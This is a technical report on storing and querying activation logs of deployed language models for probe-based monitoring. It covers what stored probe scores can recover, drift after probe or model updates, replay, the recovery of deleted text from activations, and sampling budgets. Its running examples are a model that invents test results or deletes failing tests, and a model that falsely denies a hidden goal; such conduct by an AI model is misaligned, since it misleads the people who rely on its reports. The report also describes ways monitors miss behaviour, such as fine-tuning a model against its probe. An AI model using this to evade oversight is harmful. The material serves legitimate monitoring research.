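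### What a later probe can recover

Suppose the company runs $k$ linear probes on one layer and stores all their scores for every token. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the probes' weight vectors, and we leave out the constants, the log holds

$$z = Wx.$$

A log of $k$ probe scores is a projection of the activation $x$ onto $k$ directions. A change in the activation perpendicular to a probe's weight vector does not affect that probe's score (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The log therefore does not record changes perpendicular to all $k$ weight vectors.

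In June, staff train a new probe with weights $u$ and want its scores for March. They can split $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ that is a weighted sum of the stored probes' weight vectors, and a part $u_\perp$ that is perpendicular to all of them. If none of the stored vectors is a weighted sum of the others, then

$$u \cdot x = c \cdot z + u_\perp \cdot x, \qquad c = (WW^\top)^{-1}Wu.$$

Staff can calculate $c \cdot z$ exactly from the log, but the log has no record of $u_\perp \cdot x$.

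If $u$ points in a random direction, the recoverable part is tiny. Choose axes so that the first $k$ of the $d$ dimensions cover everything the stored probes can measure. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, $1/d$. The expected share in the first $k$ dimensions is therefore

$$\frac{k}{d} = \frac{100}{8{,}192} \approx 1.2\%.$$

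That is a share of the squared length, so about 11% of the length remains. Suppose, as in the random projection example, that a behaviour moves the activation by $5\sigma$ along $u$ and that the noise is $\sigma$ in every direction. The stored scores then reduce the separation to $0.55\sigma$. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, recall falls from 97% to about 0.6%. A non-linear classifier on the stored scores would do no better, because the log doesn't contain the rest of the signal.

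The same argument applies to mean scores per conversation, with the mean activation in place of $x$. It does not apply to maximum scores, because these may come from different tokens.

Stored probes may capture much more of a probe for a real behaviour than of a random direction, because real behaviours are related. A probe for invented test results probably has something in common with probes for other false claims. If the stored probes captured 49% of its squared length, the separation would be $3.5\sigma$ and recall about 66%. Activations also vary more in some directions than in others, so even perpendicular probes can have correlated scores. Staff could therefore predict part of the missing term from the stored scores, but a prediction that works on ordinary traffic may still fail on ten unusual conversations.

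A company could measure this by leaving behaviours out:

1. Train probes for a large and varied set of behaviours on the same layer.
2. Remove one behaviour, along with any close relatives, from the set.
3. Train a classifier for the removed behaviour using only the other probes' scores, and another using the full activations, with the same labelled examples.
4. Compare their recall at a strict false-positive rate, and repeat for each behaviour.

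In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained many deception probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different pair of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on ten datasets. Even when they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC was 0.797. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained evidence of deception that no single existing probe captured well, although a combination of several scores might have captured more of it.

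### How a new probe or model can imitate a trend

Suppose exactly 2,000 of the million conversations every day contain an invented test result. The company replaces its probe in May and its model in July. It keeps a fixed reference set of 1,000 conversations with an invented result and 10,000 without one, and rescores the set after each change.

| Month | Probe and model | Daily flags | Reference cases flagged | Harmless references flagged | Corrected daily cases |
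|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Probe 1, model A | 2,598 | 800 of 1,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 2,000 |
| May | Probe 2, model A | 3,796 | 900 of 1,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 2,000 |
| July | Probe 2, model B | 2,198 | 600 of 1,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 2,000 |

A chart of daily flags would show a 46% rise and then a 42% fall, though the behaviour was equally common throughout. The reference conversations stay the same, so a change in their results must come from the probe or the model. Staff can correct the count by putting the new error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. The correction is less precise than it appears in the table, because three extra false alarms among the harmless reference conversations in March would lower the estimate by about 375 cases.

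Staff can test a new probe on saved activations of the reference set, which take up 180 GB for one layer. To test a new model, they have to run it on the reference transcripts and collect fresh examples from it, because it may invent results in a different way.

Changes of this size seem realistic in production. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% on production traffic for four successive classifier systems. A company that used them in turn might see refusals fall by about half and then rise by more than a third with no change in users' behaviour. But the systems did not all protect the same model, so the differences may not be due to the classifiers alone.

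When a new model is derived from the old one, its activations may remain similar enough for an old probe to work. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the other to follow instructions. The direction separating harmful from safe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

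That result concerns ranking and does not show that an old threshold still works. If an update raised every score by 0.3 standard deviations, AUROC would not change. But with normally distributed scores, a threshold that had produced 1,000 false alarms a day would produce about 2,600.

How well a probe transfers also depends on token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between models from before and after post-training. The probes lost little accuracy at positions within the text, but transferred only partially at the final position, where the model forms its answer. A probe that reads only the last prompt token may therefore need more checking after an update.

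*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model against its own monitor can lower a frozen probe's score while the unwanted behaviour continues. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of validating its truth probes on held-out data, then measuring how the frozen probes drift on each fine-tuned model.

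A reference set can't reveal a false trend caused by changes in traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the selected probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 6.71% on harmless short questions about cybersecurity. If such questions grew from 1% to 5% of the running example's traffic, false alarms would rise from about 7,600 to 10,000 a day even with no increase in attacks. Staff can check for this by counting flags separately for each kind of conversation.

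### How trained probes do on new data

A probe can also be unreliable from the first day if live traffic differs from its training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic examples to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They used layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B and tested the probes on six different sources, including medical records and human conversations with chatbots. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Real traffic would probably be harder, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets.

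Individual words caused some of the probe's errors. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but the rating changed when the researchers removed "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a test source to the training data significantly improved the probes. A company that had stored activations could apply the improved probe to old conversations, but one that had kept only the old scores could apply it only to new conversations.

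Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on the same high-stakes data with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their attention probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 on familiar data to 0.755 on human conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues' probe had reached about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but other differences between the studies probably matter too, because McKenzie and colleagues' own comparison found a much smaller gap between the 8B model (0.887) and the 70B one (0.916).

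The evidence on deception probes is also mixed. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B. It averaged 0.689 across their ten datasets and scored 0.374 on one of them, which is worse than guessing. The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, so changing the wording alone creates a new probe version.

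von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found one reason for such failures. They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, so that the prompt could not give the answer away. In a separate test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

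| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. If a customer's instructions require every reply to report that the tests passed, an invented result complies with them, so a probe with this flaw might give it a low score. The new probe avoids the problem because its training data includes false answers that obey instructions, but von Klinski and colleagues expect other misleading patterns to remain.

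Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes got better at detecting hidden side tasks as the number of training transcripts grew. They also tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. Their axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, although it was impossible to tell them apart from the text alone. At the chosen threshold, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones. Most of the training transcripts were artificial, so error rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

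### Which queries survive

The table assumes that the company stores the scores of about 100 probes.

| What the log keeps | Counting | Searching | Discovering | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every token | Known behaviours, at any threshold | Cases with a similar pattern of scores | Unusual combinations of known properties | Yes, for events the probes detect |
| Highest score and its position | Known behaviours, at any threshold | Same, but less precisely | Same, but less precisely | Strongest events only |
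| Flag per conversation | At the original threshold | Almost none | Almost none | No |
| Daily count | Totals at the original threshold | No | No | No |

Counting works well if staff keep measuring the probes' error rates. Searching from an example is much harder. If the example is an invented test result, the conversations with the most similar scores might include every reply that reports a success, true or false. Discovery is harder still, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that choosing concepts in advance can create blind spots. The main exception is a new behaviour that combines properties the company already measures. If the company had probes for editing test files and for announcing success, a cluster of conversations with high scores on both could lead staff to those in which the model deleted a failing test.

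Ordering requires a score at every token, and the probe's training has to make the timing of those scores meaningful. Training labels usually cover a whole exchange. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the scores for the opening towards uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and giving the average at token $t$, $\bar z_t$, the weight

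$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Low-scoring tokens have little weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appears.

In live use, the scores are smoothed with a moving average, which delays and flattens sudden changes. A log for ranking queries should store the raw scores. Staff can smooth them later, but recovering raw scores from smoothed ones would magnify any rounding errors.

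## Combining compact codes with full samples and replay

A company that keeps its transcripts and its model's weights may not need an activation log, because staff can rerun the model on an old conversation and recompute the activations at every layer and token. The transcripts also take up much less space than the activations would.

To replay a conversation, staff feed the model the saved token identifiers, including those of its original reply, and it processes them all in one pass. The model doesn't generate a new reply, so the randomness in choosing each token makes no difference. The transcript has to include the identifiers as well as the text, because different token sequences can spell the same sentence.

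### One complete layer determines the later ones

Replay works because the model computes each layer from the one before it. If the log holds layer 40's activations at every position, staff can compute every later layer through to the output. A transcript is the smallest record of this kind, because its token identifiers determine the vectors that enter the first layer.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove this for the usual transformer design. They also show that the keys and values a server caches for attention contain no information beyond what is in the residual stream. They tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. When they inserted the residual vectors from one run into a run on a different task, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the run that supplied the vectors, whichever layer they used. When they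 removed the cache and recomputed everything, all six models generated the same 30 tokens as they had with the cache. In some layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, as in 29 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3-4B. Recomputing the keys in those layers also requires each token's position in the window, so a log should record token positions.

Replay from a stored layer requires that layer at every position up to the token being computed. To compute layer 41 at token 500, the model needs layer 40 at all of the first 500 tokens, because attention can use any of them. A log that keeps only the last token of each sentence can't be used to compute even the next layer, and neither can one that keeps every reply token but drops the prompt. Positions can be missing only from the end of a conversation, since the first 300 positions are enough to compute the later layers for those 300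 tokens.

If the transcript exists, storing a complete middle layer saves only computation. Starting a replay at layer 40 of 80 roughly halves the computation, but the stored layer takes 4,096 times as much space as the text.

### What can go wrong with a replay

Replay is impossible once the company has deleted the transcript, which it may have to do because of a promise to customers, a fixed retention period or a user's request. Replay also needs the model's weights, which are easier to keep. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, the same as 35 days of the example's text. But a company that rents its model from another developer may lose access when the developer retires the model.

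The saved conversation may also leave out text that the model read, such as a system prompt, retrieved documents and tool descriptions that don't appear in a customer-facing transcript. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and decoding settings were in use when the chatbot answered the customer. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and they propose a single tamper-evident record of every change. The decoding settings matter least for replay, because the saved reply already reflects them.

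Sinha kept track of this problem by labelling whether each activation came from the exact text the model had read or from a prompt rebuilt from the case's exported fields. In a test of whether a probe could tell attacked cases from clean ones, the AUROC was 1.000 with exact prompts and 0.999 with rebuilt ones. Rebuilding the prompts did no visible damage, but the task was so easy that there was little room for a difference, and the two kinds of capture also came from different points in the agent's work.

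A more serious error earlier in the same project inflated the results. Some capture prompts gave the answer away because they contained the tool call that the agent was about to make, or the state of the attack. Sinha caught the leak because every run saved a manifest of its settings, along with records that included a hash (a short fingerprint) of each prompt. A company could store a 32-byte hash of each conversation's exact token sequence, for a total of 32 MB a day, and check its replays against these hashes.

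Even an exact prompt may not give identical activations, because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In bf16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Chips usually add in higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but a different chip or batch size can still change the order of the additions. Qasim and colleagues' proof of exact recomputation assumes that this order stays the same. Few people seem to have measured how much this affects probes. Sinha reports that on an early set of 60 cases, using bf16 on a different accelerator changed the probe's result for two borderline ones. Differences of that size should hardly affect a search that starts from the highest scores, but they could affect a count that depends on a strict threshold.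 Staff should therefore set the threshold on replayed activations rather than reuse one from live traffic.

The last limit is computing time. At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached, one eight-GPU machine would need about 20 hours to replay a day of the example's traffic and 26 days to replay all of March. Replaying 1,000 selected conversations would take only 71 seconds, and a compact code can help staff choose them. The combination fails if staff can't detect the behaviour from the code, because they then won't select the relevant conversations.

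### Storing or regenerating

Researchers who train probes face a similar choice between storing activations and recomputing them, and two large developers give opposite advice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends storing activations on disk when the probes use a single layer. Google DeepMind's researchers saved the activations once and could then train probes on machines too small to hold the full Gemini model, and evaluate them on ordinary processors. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found it better to recompute activations inside the training loop, because moving stored activations in and out of the accelerators' memory took far longer than regenerating them. They could also use each recomputed set for several probes at once.

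The Google DeepMind researchers think the number of layers explains the disagreement. The amount of stored data grows with every layer a probe uses, but regenerating activations takes about as long for one late layer as for all of them, because the model has to compute the earlier layers anyway.

The running example shows where the balance changes. A disk that delivers 1 GiB per second can supply one layer's activations for 65,536 tokens per second, while Goodfire's machine regenerates 14,000. For $L$ layers, the disk supplies

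$$\frac{65{,}536}{L} \text{ tokens per second},$$

so reading is faster for up to four layers and regenerating is faster from five. With all 80 layers, the disk supplies only 819 tokens per second and regeneration is 17 times as fast. A faster disk would move the crossover, and a fair comparison would include the price of the GPUs, but storage would still become less attractive with each added layer.

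When prompts are very long, activations from even one layer can be hard to handle. In the example's model, a 900,000-token prompt takes 14.7 GB at a single layer. Google DeepMind's researchers normally loaded all the training activations into memory once and used them for 1,000 passes, but with long prompts they had to keep swapping data in and out. This swapping accounts for the 22-fold rise in training cost, even with a custom loading system that made the accelerators about five times as productive.

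Companies have less reason to store activations from deployment than researchers have to store them for training. A training run reads the same vectors hundreds of times, while staff may never query most of a deployment log. But researchers keep their training texts, so they can always regenerate the activations. A company that deletes its users' conversations can't, which makes stored activations more valuable to it.

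### Activations can reveal the deleted text

Deleting a transcript while keeping its activations may not protect the user. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under common conditions, two different prompts almost never give a model the same activation at the last token. If a developer starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, the probability of ending up with a model in which any two prompts share that activation is zero.

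They also present SIPIT, a method for recovering the text from the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. It recovers the prompt one token at a time, in order. To find the 100th token, for example, it adds a candidate to the 99 already recovered, runs the model, and compares the result with the stored activation. Only the right token gives a match. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On Llama 3.1 8B, it tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 candidates, for each token.

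In a test on GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds on average. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered every ten-token prompt but took about nine minutes for each. At that rate per token, a 1,000-token conversation would take 15 hours. This would be impractical for reconstructing a whole day's traffic, but someone could use it to read one person's conversation.

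In a follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method on GPT-2. At its most thorough settings, the method recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Its errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly, so the rare failures would do little to hide a name or an illness. A wrong token leaves a mismatch with the stored activations, so the method can detect its mistakes without the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the text.

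Compressing activations does not reliably prevent someone from recovering the prompt. SIPIT tolerates errors in the stored activations as long as each is smaller than half the distance to the nearest wrong candidate. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) looked for different prompts with identical last-token activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models. It found none at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, and a modest number after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Most prompts still had distinct 4-bit vectors, although that does not prove that anyone could recover the text from them efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' 4-bit test rounded the model's weights rather than its activations, so it does not show how well SIPIT would work on a 4-bit log.

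Smaller records reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering a prompt from its last token's activation alone, but someone who suspected a particular prompt could run it through the model and check whether the activation matched. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends their proof to the model's output probabilities, so a log of those could identify prompts too. It also notes that the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. Even a 2-byte score, which is too small to encode a conversation, can record that the user asked about something dangerous.

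Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should be subject to the same data-protection duties as the prompts. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 argument that a model's weights are not personal data, which concerned training data rather than activations from a user's conversation. Their results are good reason for a company to give activations the same access controls and deletion date as the text, though the paper is not a legal ruling. Sharing a deletion date also limits what full activations can add to a transcript archive, because conversations that can't be replayed are often ones whose text the company had agreed to delete.

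### Random samples

Full activations from a random sample of conversations show what the compact codes miss, because the selection does not depend on any detector. The difficulty is including enough cases of a rare behaviour. With ten invented test results in a million daily conversations, there are 300 in 30 days. With a capture rate of $r$, the sample contains an average of $\lambda = 300r$ cases, and the chance of at least two is approximately

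$$1 - (1+\lambda)e^{-\lambda}.$$

Two is the minimum for seeing in the sample itself that the behaviour recurs.

| Share of conversations captured | Average cases in 30 days | Chance of at least two | One layer, per day | All 80 layers, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 4% | 16.4 GB | 1.31 TB |
| 1% | 3 | 80% | 164 GB | 13.1 TB |
| 3% | 9 | 99.9% | 492 GB | 39.3 TB |

Storing all layers of 0.1% of conversations takes 1.31 TB. The company could use the same space to store one layer of 8% of conversations, and the sample would then contain an average of 24 cases in 30 days instead of 0.3. For rare behaviours, storing more conversations will usually be more useful than storing more layers, provided that the behaviour can be read from the chosen layer.

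These are only the chances that the sample captures the cases. Staff could still miss them, because a 1% sample holds 300,000 conversations after 30 days and the three with invented test results would not stand out. The sample becomes more useful once somebody finds an example elsewhere, because staff can then search it for similar activations.

What the sample preserves also depends on whether the company picks whole conversations, individual tokens or whole accounts. Picking whole conversations keeps the order of events. If each of the 300 false claims were ten tokens long, picking individual tokens at the same 1% rate would include at least one token from about 29 of them, but usually just one, with no context. Picking whole accounts would preserve patterns across a user's conversations, but if all 300 false claims came from three accounts, a 1% sample of accounts would have a 97% chance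 of missing every one.

### Triggered captures

Triggered capture keeps full activations only when a detector flags a conversation. With the detector from the earlier example, the company would capture about 1,009 conversations a day, including nine of the ten with invented test results. After 30 days it would have 270 of these cases, compared with an average of three from a 1% random sample. At one layer, all the captured conversations together would take a tenth of the space of the random sample.

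The trigger's threshold has a large effect on how much storage is needed. Cunningham and colleagues' first probe escalated 5.5% of Claude traffic. Capturing activations at that rate would take 901 GB a day for one layer and 72 TB for all 80. Their whole system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, which would reduce the daily storage to 8.2 GB for one layer and 655 GB for all 80.

If the detector needs the whole reply, the server has to hold the activations until the reply is finished. Activations from one layer take 16.4 MB for a 1,000-token conversation, but those from all 80 layers take 1.31 GB, which a busy server may not have room for. The company could instead replay flagged conversations within a few hours, while it still has the exact prompt and is running the same model.

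Triggered captures are a poor record of behaviours the detector was not built for, and they distort estimates of prevalence. Suppose the company keeps every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest. After 30 days it has about 330,000 conversations, and about 0.08% of them contain an invented test result. The true prevalence is 0.001%, so the raw share is 82 times too high.

Staff can correct this by weighting each case by the inverse of its capture probability, a method statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If $S$ is the set of captured conversations, $y_i$ is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability of capturing conversation $i$, then

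$$\hat N = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

estimates the total number of cases. A flagged case has a capture probability of 1 and counts once. An unflagged case has a probability of 0.01 and counts as 100, because it stands for 99 others that the company probably did not capture.

In the example, the detector flags 270 of the 300 cases and misses 30. The random sample has a 74% chance of containing none of the missed cases, which gives an estimate of 270, and a 22% chance of containing one, which gives 370. The estimates average 300, with a standard deviation of 54. Estimates from a 1% random sample alone would also average 300, but with a standard deviation of 172, so the trigger makes the estimate more precise as well as finding more cases.

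Staff still have to determine which captured conversations are true cases, and they can't read all 330,000. If they read a random tenth of the unflagged ones, each case they find there counts as 1,000. The estimate remains correct on average but becomes much less precise.

Weighting also can't correct for conversations that had no chance of capture. If the company keeps only flagged conversations, the estimate leaves out every case the trigger missed. It also leaves out customers whose data the company may not retain. Staff also need to know each conversation's probability of capture to weight it correctly. They will use the wrong weights if the company changes the trigger's threshold without recording the date, or drops captures whenever its servers are busy.

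### A budget of 1 TB a day

The table shows three illustrative ways to use 1 TB of storage a day in the running example. Nobody has tested them as complete systems. The third mix assumes that 4-bit storage works as well for sentence averages as for single-token vectors. All the records use one layer, except the triggered captures, which keep all 80 layers for a few conversations. The 1 TB doesn't include the transcripts.

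| Record | Mix for known behaviours | Mix for discovery | Mix for later probes | Queries it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 100 probes | 200 GB (every token) | 0.6 GB (highest per conversation) | 0.6 GB (highest per conversation) | Counting; ordering if kept for every token |
| Pooled vectors | 16.4 GB (one mean per conversation) | 16.4 GB (one mean per conversation) | 205 GB (one mean per sentence, at 4 bits) | Searching from an example |
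| SAE latents | 20 GB (highest per conversation) | 484 GB (every token) | 20 GB (highest per conversation) | Discovering |
| Random full samples | 164 GB (1%) | 164 GB (1%) | 492 GB (3%) | Correcting counts; training new probes |
| Triggered captures | 524 GB (400 conversations) | 262 GB (200 conversations) | 262 GB (200 conversations) | Examining known behaviours at any layer |
| **Total** | **925 GB** | **927 GB** | **979 GB** | |

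The mix for known behaviours suits a company that already has good probes and wants to see when each behaviour occurs in a conversation. If nobody has a probe for invented test results, this mix offers little on that behaviour beyond the pooled records and the roughly three cases that the random sample captures each month.

The mix for discovery spends about half the budget on SAE latents. It is the best of the three for noticing that the model has begun to delete failing tests, if the dictionary has a latent close to that behaviour. Staff can also decode the latents into approximate activations and search these at every token when a new question comes up.

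The company would choose the mix for later probes if it expects to think of better questions than it can ask now. The random sample would include about nine invented test results a month. Probes for simple concepts can work with that few examples, and staff could run a new probe on the sentence vectors from every conversation. This mix is the riskiest for privacy because its random sample contains what SIPIT needs to reconstruct 3% of conversations.

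The right choice depends heavily on how long the company keeps its transcripts. If it deletes them and the activations after 30 days, it can't use any of these mixes in June to answer a question about individual conversations in March. If it keeps transcripts and weights for a year, it can draw the random sample later and replay it. Replaying one percent of a day's traffic would take 12 minutes at Goodfire's speed. The company could then cut the stored random sample in the third mix from 3% to 0.1%, just enough to check that replayed activations match the originals. That would free 475 GB a day, which is enough room to store latents for every token, and bring the total to 968 GB.
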